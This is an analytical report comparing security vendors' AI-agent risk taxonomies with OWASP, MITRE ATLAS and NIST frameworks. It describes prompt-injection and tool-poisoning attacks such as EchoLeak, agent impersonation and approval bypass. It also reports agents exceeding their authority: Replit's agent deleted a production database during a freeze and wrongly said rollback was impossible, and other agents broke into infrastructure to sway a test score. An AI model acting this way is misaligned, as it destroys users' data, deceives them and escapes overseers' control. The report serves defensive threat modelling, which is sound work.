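# Security vendors' risk taxonomies for AI agents: how they compare with OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and NIST, and what evidence supports them

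## What agent risk taxonomies are and who publishes them

A risk taxonomy for AI agents is a set of named categories of what can go wrong with those systems, each defined and distinguished from the others. Vendor taxonomies are those written and owned by companies that sell security products or services, including Microsoft, Cisco and some specialist start-ups. Public taxonomies come from standards bodies, government institutes and open communities. The main publishers of these are OWASP, a community best known for its lists of web security flaws; MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that maintains a collection of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS; and NIST, the US government's standards institute.

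### Why an agent's failures are actions

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works on a task over several steps by calling tools, keeping state and acting on other systems. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice inviting comment from developers and security researchers, describes an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the surrounding software that gives the model its tools. NIST limited its questions to systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves. It excluded chatbots, as well as systems that look up documents for a model but do not act autonomously.

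The distinction matters because an agent can carry out its own mistakes. If a chatbot writes a faulty database command, nothing happens until somebody runs it, whereas an agent with access to the database runs the command itself, reads the result and continues from there. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 66 studies, describes this as a loop. A hostile input alters the model's reasoning, the resulting decision changes the agent's stored notes or calls a tool, the tool changes something in the outside world, and the agent later reads that changed state and acts on it.

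How much damage follows depends heavily on what the agent has permission to do. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an invented company that gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it can rewrite contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step. Security writers call this problem excessive agency, meaning that the agent has, or uses, more authority than its task requires or its user granted.

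A tool is any software the model can call, such as a search engine, a mail client or a command line. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to external tools and data. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced MCP in 2024, according to Granados (2026) in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*. In *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), Microsoft's red team calls MCP the de facto standard. MCP also opens a route for attack, because the model reads a plain-language description of each tool when selecting one, and whoever writes that description has some influence over the agent.

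Memory is information that the agent keeps about the user, the task or its surroundings, for one session or much longer. It makes agents more useful, but it also lets one piece of planted text affect the agent's work weeks later.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not intend. In direct prompt injection, an attacker types the text into the system. In indirect prompt injection, the text arrives in content the agent reads while working, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output. The attack works because a language model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, the whitepaper by Bryan, Severi and colleagues behind Microsoft's taxonomy, uses the label XPIA, for cross-domain prompt injection, and notes that it is interchangeable with "indirect prompt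 injection". A reader comparing two taxonomies could easily count the two terms as separate risks. A crosswalk, a table matching the categories of one taxonomy to those of another, helps prevent this mistake.

Red teaming means making authorised attempts to cause a system to fail in order to find its weaknesses. Testers of agents have to examine whole sequences of actions, because each step can look harmless even when the sequence is harmful.

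### Two events: Replit and EchoLeak

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit, a service whose coding agent writes and runs software from instructions in plain English. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent made unauthorised changes to live systems and wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze Lemkin had declared on code and actions. No attacker was involved, and the agent had the access it needed to delete the live database. The freeze was a text instruction that the model could fail to follow, and Lemkin complained afterwards that the service offered no way to enforce it.

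The agent's messages then made things worse by stating that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, was impossible. Lemkin later found that the rollback did work, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Press accounts also quote messages in which the agent appears to confess to panic, but these are poor evidence of what went wrong, since a language model will produce a plausible account of its own conduct whenever a user asks for one. The deletion itself is better supported, because Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it publicly. He also announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent plans without changing the code.

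The other event came a month earlier, when Aim Security, a start-up that sells protection for AI systems, disclosed a flaw it named EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and other Office programs. According to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, an attacker sends an innocent-looking email that contains hidden instructions. Copilot reads the email, follows the instructions, pulls sensitive information out of internal files and hides where they came from. *EchoLeak*, by the company's researchers at Aim Labs, lists what an attacker could reach: the chat history, any documents Copilot had fetched, and details such as user and organisation names.

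Aim called this a "zero-click" attack. The victim did not have to open the email or click on anything in it, but did have to be using Copilot. Goldman describes Copilot scanning mail in the background, but *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events involving agents, specifies that Copilot retrieved the email during a session that the user had started. EchoLeak is also a borderline case of an agent failure if one applies NIST's exclusion of document-retrieval systems strictly.

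Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May and had resolved the flaw by the June announcement. Microsoft told Goldman that no customers had been affected. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but the registry, which covers disclosures up to September 2026, also contains no documented harm to a customer.

Kumar and colleagues use these two events to distinguish realised harm from demonstrated capability, which many discussions of "AI incidents" fail to do. Realised harm is a failure with a documented consequence for a real party. Demonstrated capability is a failure that someone has shown to be possible, in a test or a disclosure, with no known victim. Replit is a case of realised harm because Lemkin temporarily lost the data, although he later got it back. EchoLeak is a demonstrated capability, even though the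 attack worked against a widely used live product.

The registry classifies incidents by what happened to people, regardless of the motives of those involved. It counts one research demonstration as realised harm because the researchers' code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not agreed to take part. An agent that misbehaves with no attacker present and damages nothing is a near miss. The paper discloses that its authors' employer sells agent-security products, though excluding laboratory demonstrations from realised harm does little to serve that commercial interest. Neither label indicates how often such incidents occur. EchoLeak showed that a certain kind of theft was feasible, and Replit showed that a certain kind of accident had happened, but estimating the likelihood of either would require knowing how many agents were running without trouble.

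EchoLeak also started an argument over what to call the flaw. Aim Labs classed it as an "LLM scope violation", presented this as a new threat that no existing public guardrail dealt with, and offered its own guardrail against it. According to Information Security Buzz, the company reasoned that the flaw touched three classes in OWASP's list for language-model applications but that none described it precisely enough. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, Simon Willison (2025), an independent software developer who has written about prompt injection for years, called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, in which injected instructions make a system fetch private data and send it out in a web link. Both descriptions fit the facts. A narrow name may well help engineers build a defence, but it also serves the commercial interests of a company that sells one.

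### Four kinds of document

Whether a risk is "missing" from a taxonomy depends partly on the kind of document. People call nearly all of these documents frameworks, but there are at least four kinds, and each would describe an attack like EchoLeak differently.

A ranked list contains the few risks its compilers consider most important. The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications runs from "Agent Goal Hijack" to "Rogue Agents". Hidden instructions in an email would come under goal hijacking, in which an outside party's input replaces or redirects the agent's objective. Because there are only ten headings, they have to be broad, and a risk without its own heading is either left out or included under a related one.

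A matrix of attack techniques, such as MITRE ATLAS, lays out the stages of an attacker's operation. Each column represents one of the attacker's aims, such as getting in or stealing data, and lists the methods that serve it. The email attack would appear as a path across several columns. This layout helps defenders see where to interrupt an attack, but it suits accidents less well because they have no attacker.

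A catalogue of failure modes starts from the ways a system can fail, whether or not an attacker causes the failure, so it can include both indirect prompt injection and simple misinterpretation of an instruction. Bryan and colleagues built Microsoft's catalogue using failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method in which analysts identify how a system can fail and trace what each failure would lead to.

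A set of controls lists safeguards. The standard example is NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a general catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems. It would cover the email attack only indirectly, through measures such as restricting what a system can reach or recording what it does.

Documents often combine risks or attacks with defences. The guidance from the six cyber agencies has five groups of risks (privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, accountability) followed by many recommended practices, and NIST also publishes a taxonomy that covers both attacks and mitigations. Comparing the number of entries in two documents therefore proves very little. A list of ten and a catalogue of thirty may be entirely consistent, and a matrix of attacks may omit something only because it isn't an attack.

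### Who uses them

The most common recommendation is threat modelling, in which a team works out, before a system goes live, how it could fail or be attacked. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to do this with up-to-date taxonomies, such as OWASP's and MITRE's. In the procedure Microsoft describes for its own taxonomy, a team goes through each category, asks whether and under what conditions the failure can occur in its system, and then checks whether any existing control would detect or prevent it.

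Taxonomies can also shape test plans. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) recommends the company's taxonomy to security staff as a guide to probing a system before launch, and the 2026 update tells red teams to treat seven new categories as mandatory. The choice of categories probably matters most in practice here, because a team that builds its tests from a list will tend not to test for what the list leaves out. Baek and colleagues point out that even listed threats may go untested, since surveys and frameworks name many that nobody has systematically tried against a working agent.

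Taxonomies take on a more commercial role in purchasing. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* uses OWASP's list to present Copilot Studio, the company's product for building agents. This is useful to buyers, who can ask rival suppliers about the same ten risks, but it also gives every supplier an interest in which risks the list includes.

Auditors and risk managers want a stable set of items against which to check an organisation. Microsoft recommended its 2025 taxonomy to governance and risk staff as an overview of how agents fail, but its red team now describes the updated version as "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist". Such advice from publishers does not establish how many organisations follow it. In January 2026, NIST asked the industry how far developers and deployers of agents had adopted the relevant guidelines and frameworks.

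There are three competing views of vendor taxonomies. One is that vendors see the risks first, because they test and defend working systems and can publish without waiting for a committee. Another is that shared public taxonomies serve users better, because they give buyers, testers and regulators a common vocabulary that no single seller owns. The third is that commercial interest skews firms' lists of risks towards the problems their products address. Four questions can test these views against evidence. Do the vendor and public lists differ when their categories are matched by meaning rather than by label? What do tests and recorded incidents show about the risks on them? How far do vendors shape the public lists? And do the products a firm sells predict the risks it stresses?

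## The case for taxonomies written by security firms

Security firms say they see risks first because their red teams attack working agents and their products monitor agents in daily use. They also argue that engineers need finer categories than a top ten offers, because a heading as broad as "prompt injection" is little help in writing a test or a detection rule. The security company HiddenLayer complains in *About the APE Taxonomy* that "prompt injection" can refer to the way an attack arrives, the technique behind it, the model's behaviour, the attacker's aim or the resulting damage.

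Microsoft and Cisco are the most useful firms to examine, since each has published two versions of its taxonomy and explained what it changed.

### Microsoft's two versions

Microsoft's AI Red Team published the first version of its taxonomy of agent failures in April 2025. Bryan and colleagues sort its 27 failure modes in two ways. The first separates security failures, which compromise the confidentiality, availability or integrity of the system, from safety failures, which harm users or society. The second separates novel failures, which can occur only in agents, from existing ones, which also affect other AI systems but matter more in agents. Only ten of the 27 are novel.

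One novel security failure is agent impersonation, in which an attacker adds an agent called "security_agent" to a system that already has one of that name, and the system passes work to the impostor. Unfair allocation is a novel safety failure. For example, a scheduling agent with no clear priorities might favour staff in the United States and leave colleagues elsewhere with worse working hours. The existing failures include memory poisoning, excessive agency and misinterpretation of instructions.

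One of the scenarios resembles the Replit accident, which happened three months later. In the scenario, an agent that adds entries to a database detects that storage is running out and deletes all the old entries to make room. The resemblance is some evidence that vendors can see a risk early, but it isn't very strong. Nobody has reported that Replit's agent was short of storage, and an agent deleting a database is not a difficult accident to imagine.

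Microsoft's accounts of how much testing this first version was based on differ in emphasis. When it released the taxonomy, Microsoft listed internal red teaming of its own agents as the first step, followed by reviews across the company and interviews with outside developers. It said this approach grounded the taxonomy in "concrete and realistic failures". By June 2026, Microsoft was describing the same document as "largely forward-looking" and based on interviews, threat modelling and "early operational experience". These accounts are compatible, but a reader in 2025 could reasonably have thought the list drew more on observed failures than Microsoft now says it did.

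The second version, of June 2026, responds to four developments. One is the rapid spread of open-source agent software, above all OpenClaw, which launched in January 2026. An early security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it, and its marketplace for add-ons contained 336 malicious ones. Another is the growth of MCP, with 99 published vulnerabilities in related software during 2025. The third is the arrival in production of agents that operate a computer through its screen. The last is a year of red-team work against deployed agents. The revision adds seven failure modes:

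- Agentic supply chain compromise: a component from a third party, such as a plugin, a prompt template or an MCP server, carries plain-language instructions that change the agent's behaviour. The attacker does not have to alter any program file.
- Goal hijacking: hostile instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's final goal without fully compromising the agent.
- Inter-agent trust escalation: a compromised agent presents a false identity or inflated permissions to the agent coordinating the work, which accepts the claim without checking it.
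- Computer-use agent visual attack: an agent that works through a graphical interface picks up instructions that a person would not notice, such as tiny text or elements outside the visible part of the screen.
- Session context contamination: an attacker introduces information early in a long session that biases the agent's later reasoning, and no single step looks suspicious enough to trigger a safety control.
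- MCP or plugin abuse: an attacker exploits the protocol itself, for example by poisoning a tool's description or by using a malicious server to override the behaviour of a trusted one.
- Capability or architecture disclosure: the agent reveals details such as its tools, the structure of its instructions or the rules for when it asks a human for approval, and an attacker uses them to plan the next step.

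These categories overlap. A poisoned tool description on a third-party MCP server fits both supply chain compromise and MCP abuse, and it is also goal hijacking if it redirects the agent's objective. Microsoft separated goal hijacking from the older category of agent compromise because the first version of its taxonomy had not distinguished how an attacker gets in from what the attacker wants. The distinction is sensible, but it also means one attack can count under several headings, so the number of findings in each category will depend on how testers classify them.

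All seven additions describe attacks or information that helps an attacker. The 2025 entries that cover accidents remain in the taxonomy, but a year of testing added no new ones. This may just reflect the method, since a red team's job is to attack.

Microsoft also states that its testing confirmed some of its earlier predictions and falsified others, but in the announcement it does not identify the falsified ones or mention removing any entries from the list. The confirmed predictions include getting round human approval, which was in the 2025 list and was the failure that testers exploited most consistently.

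The revision also gives a rough idea of how quickly vendors respond. Microsoft included OpenClaw in its reasoning about five months after OpenClaw launched. It took longer to add a dedicated MCP category, which appeared in June 2026, after a year in which dozens of flaws in MCP software had been published and about six months after Cisco published its own MCP list.

### Cisco's levels of detail

Cisco's argument depends more on the detail of its taxonomy. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, December 2025) arranges threats on four levels. An objective is what the attacker wants, a technique is a general method of getting it, a subtechnique is a variant of that method, and a procedure is the exact sequence of steps, tools or code. The report contains 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. It does not list procedures systematically,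 because there are too many and they change too quickly.

The impersonation objective shows how the levels work. It contains a single technique with the same name, which divides into two subtechniques. One of these, trusted agent spoofing, covers an attacker who registers a malicious tool under the same name as a company's legitimate database tool and gives it higher priority, so that agents call the attacker's tool instead. A tester can build that attack from the description, but would find it hard to do so from the word "impersonation" alone. Cisco's *The New Baseline for AI Security* recommends the objectives to executives, the techniques to security managers and the subtechniques to engineers and researchers. Cisco also maintains separate lists of 14 threats to MCP, 17 to a protocol for communication between agents, and 22 to the AI supply chain.

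The taxonomy contains less detail about agents than its total of 112 subtechniques suggests. Twenty-five of them are types of harmful content, such as profanity, animal abuse and unauthorised legal advice, which matter at least as much for chatbots. Chang and colleagues explain how they derived these 25, but not the rest of the taxonomy. They reviewed research, datasets, published standards and existing content filters, and merged the categories they found. They give design principles for the attacker objectives, but no comparable account of how they chose them.

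A more serious weakness was that the 2025 structure assumed an attacker. Chang and colleagues define the objectives as "high-level attacker goals". A few entries, such as hallucination, need no attacker, but none clearly covers an agent that exceeds its authority unprompted. Replit's agent had done that five months before the report came out, and Microsoft had listed excessive agency in April 2025. Cisco did say in the report that an agentic supplement would follow shortly.

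### Cisco's 2026 revision

Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* closed the gap in September 2026 by introducing an objective, "Agentic Autonomy Failures", for cases in which an agent goes wrong without an identifiable outside instruction. The objective has three techniques and eight subtechniques.

Excessive agency covers an agent that acts beyond its authority, for instance by skipping a required approval or using a tool outside its task. Goal drift covers an agent that changes course by itself. It may add unauthorised work, substitute a different goal, or gradually abandon its constraints over a long session. Reward hacking covers an agent that optimises for the appearance of success, for example by gaming a metric or working around a check on its work. Cisco cites the Replit deletion as excessive agency. Its other example is from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was running with reduced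 safeguards broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to influence the scoring of a test. Cisco classifies that event as both reward hacking and excessive agency.

Cisco distinguishes goal hijacking from goal drift by where the new direction came from. It counts a case as hijacking if a user, an attacker, a tool's response or a poisoned document supplied the direction, and as drift if nobody can identify an outside instruction. It separates the two because they call for different controls, but the classification depends on how good the records are. An investigator who no longer has the web page that contained the injected text will find no outside instruction and may well record an attack as drift.

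The other large change was to merge prompt injection with jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its own safety rules. The 2025 version had a separate objective for each, and goal hijacking now covers both. Cisco argues that many of the same tricks work for both, so researchers would probably disagree about how to classify the hardest attacks, and that this ambiguity can make labels worse and detection less reliable. The lower levels still record the source of the input and the appropriate defences.

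This complicates the argument for finer categories, since a distinction only helps if people can apply it consistently. But the old distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injections was useful. The user is normally the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in an indirect prompt injection such as EchoLeak, and a developer needs to know which is happening to decide which inputs to trust. Cisco keeps that information at a lower level of its taxonomy, so executives who follow its advice and read only the objectives will no longer see it.

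HiddenLayer had a similar complaint about the vagueness of "prompt injection" but took the opposite approach. It separates what an analyst can observe in a prompt from what the attacker appears to want, because the same trick can serve several aims.

The revision also reused some codes for different risks, a problem Cisco does not discuss. In the 2025 report, OB-002 stood for jailbreak, and AITech-2.1 was the technique under it. In the 2026 version, OB-002 stands for Agentic Autonomy Failures and AITech-2.1 for excessive agency. If a company tagged its test results with these codes before September 2026, its records now appear to describe a different problem. This could also affect other documents that refer to the codes. Cisco has announced, for example, that AIUC-1, a standard for evaluating AI agents, will map its requirements to Cisco's techniques. Vendors count fast revision as an advantage,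 but people also use a taxonomy as a reference, so its codes need to keep their meanings or at least carry a version number.

### Written constitutions for borderline cases

Even when a category is well chosen, people still have to decide which cases belong in it. Cisco admits that existing taxonomies, its own included, define a large share of their techniques too loosely for different readers to reach the same decision. It compares current practice to "I know it when I see it", a US Supreme Court justice's test for obscenity.

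The company's solution is a document it calls a constitution, which defines one category in more than 300 lines. It lists the elements a case must have and includes a decision procedure, rulings on the boundary with neighbouring categories, and worked examples. People cannot keep that much detail in mind while they label conversations, so a language model does the labelling and reads the whole document for each case.

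*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes how Cisco writes a taxonomy. For harassment, its team started with a two-paragraph public description, a workbook of rulings for human reviewers, and the instructions inside the company's classifier. The three contradicted one another on questions such as whether criticism of a public figure's professional performance is harassment. The team debated each contradiction and wrote down a ruling.

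Berlin and Swanda then have models from different companies label the same real conversations. When two models disagree about a case, the team takes this as a sign that the document is unclear, rather than simply accepting the majority answer. An AI tool traces the disagreement to a particular passage and drafts a correction, which a person accepts, changes or rejects. The team then tests the new wording on the same conversations.

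Each constitution also produces two labels, one for whether someone tried to cause harm and one for whether harmful material appeared. This is useful for agents because a harmless request can lead an agent to a poisoned document, and a single label would not show that the user had done nothing wrong.

The published results are good, but Berlin and Swanda tested only three categories: harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. Pairs of models working from paragraph-length definitions disagreed on between 2 and 66 of every 1,000 real chatbot conversations. With the constitutions, the strongest models disagreed on fewer than 3. Human annotators also used the constitutions to judge 392 conversations from a safety benchmark. On non-violent crime, three people failed to reach a unanimous verdict in 301 cases per 1,000, compared with 84 for three models. On harassment the difference was small,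 with 43 for people and 38 for models.

Agreement between models indicates that a rule is clear, but the rule may still be bad, and models trained on similar text may misread it in the same way. Berlin and Swanda reduce the second problem by using models from different companies and comparing the labels with expert judgements. A larger limitation is that none of the three categories concerns an agent's actions. To recognise goal drift, a model must follow a long record of tool calls and decide whether the objective changed, which is harder than recognising hate speech in a conversation.

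In the experiments, the team's one-paragraph descriptions of harassment and non-violent crime led to substantially different labels than the full constitution did, even though the team had derived the paragraphs from it. An outside company that adopts only Cisco's category names and short descriptions therefore cannot expect to classify cases as Cisco does. Cisco plans to let its customers query the full specifications through an AI assistant.

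The rules for autonomy failures are specific. A model assesses all of the agent's behaviour, not a single message, and distinguishes a brief deviation that the agent corrects from one that continues towards harm. A correction by the user does not count as self-correction. A verified rollback that fully restores the intended state can remove the label for a harmful outcome, but the record of the unauthorised action remains.

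In the Replit case, Lemkin's rollback would therefore not count as the agent correcting itself. If the rollback restored everything, the incident could lose its outcome label, but it would still count as a violation of the code freeze. The Agent Incident Registry counts the event as realised harm despite the recovery. Both rules are defensible, but companies using different rules would report different numbers of harmful incidents from the same logs.

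### Enkrypt AI's seven domains

Enkrypt AI, a start-up that tests and protects AI systems, works on a smaller scale. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Risk Taxonomy* has 7 domains and 18 categories:

| Domain | Categories |
|---|---|
| Governance | Goal misalignment; policy drift |
| Agent output quality | Hallucination; bias and toxicity |
| Tool misuse | API integration; supply-chain vulnerabilities; uncontrolled resource consumption; unsafe code execution |
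| Privacy | Sensitive data exposure; data exfiltration channels |
| Reliability and observability | Data and memory poisoning; opaque reasoning |
| Agent behaviour | Human manipulation; unsafe actuation |
| Access control and permissions | Credential theft; privilege escalation; confused deputy; insecure inter-agent communication |

Policy drift means the agent's behaviour gradually moves away from its original instructions. Unsafe actuation means the agent performs a destructive operation. A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its legitimate authority.

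Enkrypt AI advertises its taxonomy as a way to turn the public lists into practical controls, and maps it to OWASP, ATLAS, NIST's risk management framework, international standards and AIUC-1. The company claims the taxonomy covers all ten of OWASP's agentic risks, and labels only opaque reasoning, the inability to trace an agent's decisions, as going beyond them.

The company did this matching itself, and some of the matches to ATLAS are hard to justify. It pairs the confused deputy with "LLM Jailbreak", although an attacker can misuse an agent's authority without breaking the model's safety rules. It pairs policy drift with an attack on the AI supply chain, and opaque reasoning with the exploitation of a public-facing application. The name "AI Supply Chain Compromise" also appears under two different ATLAS codes. These matches seem to have been made more to complete the table than to identify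 equivalent risks, so a buyer could not safely use them to show that testing one category satisfies another framework.

In *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (2026), Kumar, Birur and colleagues at Enkrypt AI describe the testing method behind the scheme. They credit OWASP's work with inspiring the seven domains and do not claim to have discovered the risks by watching agents. They contribute a way to test agents in each domain. Software generates 120 hostile scenarios per domain and runs them against an agent, using only a basic description of the system. A language model then answers five to seven yes-or-no questions about each result, such as whether the agent disclosed personal information without authorisation. The scenario's score is the share of these criteria that the agent violated.

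This is the finer, practical detail that vendors promise, but the definitions and the tests don't always match. Kumar, Birur and colleagues define governance risk mathematically, as the condition

max E[R̂] ≠ max E[R*]

where R̂ is the reward the designers specified, R* is the reward they really wanted, and each side is the highest expected score that any behaviour could achieve. They mean this to capture reward hacking. It does not quite do so, because it compares two scores and not the behaviours that earn them. If the designers doubled every number in an accurate reward, the inequality would hold although the agent would behave just as they wished.

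The tests measure yet another thing. One governance scenario asks a stock-advice agent to help with insider trading. This shows whether the agent resists an improper request, which is useful, but not whether it pursues the wrong goal unprompted.

### Cisco's criticisms of the public lists

Cisco has made the most detailed case that the public lists are inadequate. Chang and colleagues rate four groups of frameworks against their own:

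| Framework | Areas covered | Areas partly covered | Areas not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | AI security | Life cycle; supply chain | Harmful content; multiple agents and tools; images, audio and other media; unified integration |
| NIST's attack taxonomy | Life cycle | The other six | None |
| OWASP | AI security | Life cycle; multiple agents and tools; supply chain | Harmful content; images, audio and other media; unified integration |
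| AI industry guidelines | None | The other six | Unified integration |
| Cisco | All seven | None | None |

Cisco's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because most of the seven areas are principles Cisco used to design its framework. A different framework would have scored highest if the table had rated how well each one ranks urgent risks, or how well it documents the evidence for each entry.

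Critics correctly note that OWASP's lists cover only the ten most prominent risks, include little about harmful content or the life cycle of a system, and lack detail on how attacks appear in practice. But Chang and colleagues themselves note that OWASP limited the scope intentionally, and the lists would be inadequate only for someone who treated them as complete. A development team with a week for security work may be better served by ten priorities than by 112 subtechniques.

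Chang and colleagues call Cisco's framework "the most comprehensive AI threat taxonomy to date". But Cisco also says, while promoting a tool for writing custom rules, that no taxonomy could fully cover every customer's cases. Its example is a bank's assistant, which should explain how a retirement account works but may not be allowed to recommend moving savings into a particular kind of fund.

Chang and colleagues object that ATLAS has gaps on agents, does not prescribe controls, and relies on documented attacks instead of anticipating new ones. The gap on agents has narrowed. Zenity, a company that secures AI agents, worked with MITRE to add the first 14 agent-focused techniques and subtechniques, and reports that the first ATLAS update of 2026 extended this coverage. The "No" that Cisco gave ATLAS for multiple agents and tools in 2025 is now out of date, whether or not it was accurate then.

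The complaint about documented attacks raises a disagreement over what a taxonomy is for. Cisco deliberately includes feasible threats that nobody has observed outside research. This gives defenders a chance to prepare, and Microsoft's early inclusion of approval bypass shows that such forecasts can be right. But unless a list marks which attacks have been observed, readers can't tell which ones to spend money on first. HiddenLayer, though also a vendor, is closer to ATLAS on this point. It says its taxonomy is most useful when it reflects real systems, credible research and repeatable tests "rather than purely hypothetical attacks".

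### How other firms justify their categories

Most of the other vendor taxonomies from 2025 and 2026 cover hostile prompts rather than everything that can go wrong with an agent. They vary considerably in how much they explain.

HiddenLayer publishes its criteria for adding entries to its list. A contributor must describe a distinct approach rather than a minor rewording of an existing prompt, explain how it differs from current entries, and supply any available examples or research that support it. The company then reviews the submission. Outsiders can at least use these criteria to challenge an entry.

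*New Frontier of GenAI Threats*, a whitepaper from the large security vendor Palo Alto Networks, sorts prompt attacks by their impact, because techniques keep changing and the consequences matter more to most practitioners. Its categories include guardrail bypass, information leakage and goal hijacking. The company matched more than 30 techniques to these categories and concluded that the scheme captures the full spectrum of such attacks. That conclusion is too strong, because almost any known attack will fit somewhere in a small set of broad consequences, so the matching was almost certain to succeed.

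CrowdStrike (2026), another large supplier, announced 18 new prompt injection techniques in July 2026 and described its collection as the industry's largest. A large collection can help people build detectors, but its size depends on how different two prompts must be to count as separate techniques. Without a rule for that, readers cannot compare CrowdStrike's total with anyone else's.

*AgentDoG* (2026), a paper on a system for detecting unsafe agent behaviour, criticises existing taxonomies for merely listing risks and for being incomplete, especially on tool use. It instead describes each risk along three independent dimensions: where the risk came from, how the agent failed, and what harm resulted. EchoLeak would then have a source (an email), a failure (following instructions hidden in data) and a potential harm (the loss of confidential information). This would avoid some of the overlap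 in Microsoft's additions, where one category names an entry point and another an attacker's goal.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) presents its risk categories together with a case study in which attacker and evaluator agents probe a working research assistant. This lets readers see the categories applied to one system.

Among the vendors, Microsoft explains most fully how it arrived at its whole list. Cisco explains this only for its harmful-content categories. Enkrypt AI describes no method on its taxonomy page, and its researchers name OWASP as their inspiration without explaining why they chose the taxonomy's seven domains. Even Microsoft's two announcements omit the number of interviews, the number of agents tested and the number of times each failure occurred. Chang and colleagues criticise AI laboratories for disclosing their methods only at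 a high level, which makes independent verification difficult. The same criticism applies to security firms that ask readers to trust their private testing.

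## The case for shared public taxonomies: OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and NIST

A shared public taxonomy makes it easier for a company to compare products for protecting its agents, because sellers can report their test results under the same categories. If one seller instead uses Cisco's 40 techniques and another uses Enkrypt AI's 18 categories, the buyer first has to work out which results concern the same risk.

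The lack of a shared vocabulary for AI security predates agents. According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide for security analysts, accounts of attacks on machine learning used to be scattered across academic papers, vendor blogs and conference talks, each with its own terms. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy that recommends ATLAS for threat modelling, reports that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as a box-ticking exercise. This is plausible, but it is based on the experience of one firm's consultants, not on measurement.

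Shared codes also make omissions easy to spot. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, refers to OWASP's codes in its AI governance framework. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* page lists six of the ten. Anyone who knows the codes can see that the other four, including tool misuse and rogue agents, are missing. Finding the same gap in a framework with its own headings would take much longer.

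The second argument is that outsiders can inspect and correct a public taxonomy. OWASP released a draft of its agent list for comment, MITRE keeps the ATLAS data in an open repository, and NIST posts comments unredacted on a public website. A company can also invite comments on its taxonomy, as HiddenLayer does, but it alone decides what to do with them.

The third argument is that no single vendor owns the shared taxonomies. One contributor to OWASP's list, the founder of the security firm SecuraAI, calls it a "vendor-neutral roadmap". Many of the other contributors also work for vendors, so it is safer to say only that no one firm can rewrite the list by itself.

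These arguments would be strongest if there were one public taxonomy. There are several, and OWASP alone publishes three that cover agents.

### OWASP's catalogue of threats

OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative published the first of the three, *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations*, in February 2025. It is a threat-modelling reference that lists 15 threats, coded T1 to T15. The consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions sorts them into threats that are new with agents, such as memory poisoning and tool misuse, and older threats that agents amplify, such as privilege compromise and resource overload. Microsoft's first taxonomy similarly separates novel failures from existing ones.

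OWASP's catalogue, a community project, came out two months before the taxonomy from Microsoft, the largest vendor. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, call the catalogue the first of its kind and point out that Microsoft's taxonomy refers to it. All three lead OWASP's work on agents, so they are hardly neutral. The dates still count against the view that vendors see the risks first, although vendor staff contributed to the catalogue.

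### The Top 10 for Agentic Applications

OWASP released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, with a small update to align the threat catalogue with it. Developers and managers can use the Top 10 to decide where to start, while the catalogue suits a team with time to work through its 15 threats. The Top 10 is separate from OWASP's older list for language-model applications, which already included excessive agency as a risk.

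The definitions and examples below come mainly from Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, a slide presentation by one of the project's leaders.

| Code and name | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Attackers hide instructions in text that the agent reads, and so change its objective | A user asks Copilot to summarise an email thread, and a hidden message makes it send earlier emails and attachments to an outsider |
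| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way, often within its permissions | A crafted request makes an agent treat valid records as "old" and delete them |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent inherits, reuses or leaks credentials, which gives it or an attacker too much access | A powerful access token leaks to a less trusted agent during a handover, and an attacker uses that agent to delete a private code repository |
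| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A third-party tool, prompt, model or agent brings in hidden or unsafe behaviour | A tool's output suggests further steps, and the agent carries them out with its own credentials |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent generates or runs unsafe code | Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent, reads an attacker's web page and runs commands that break out of its isolated environment |
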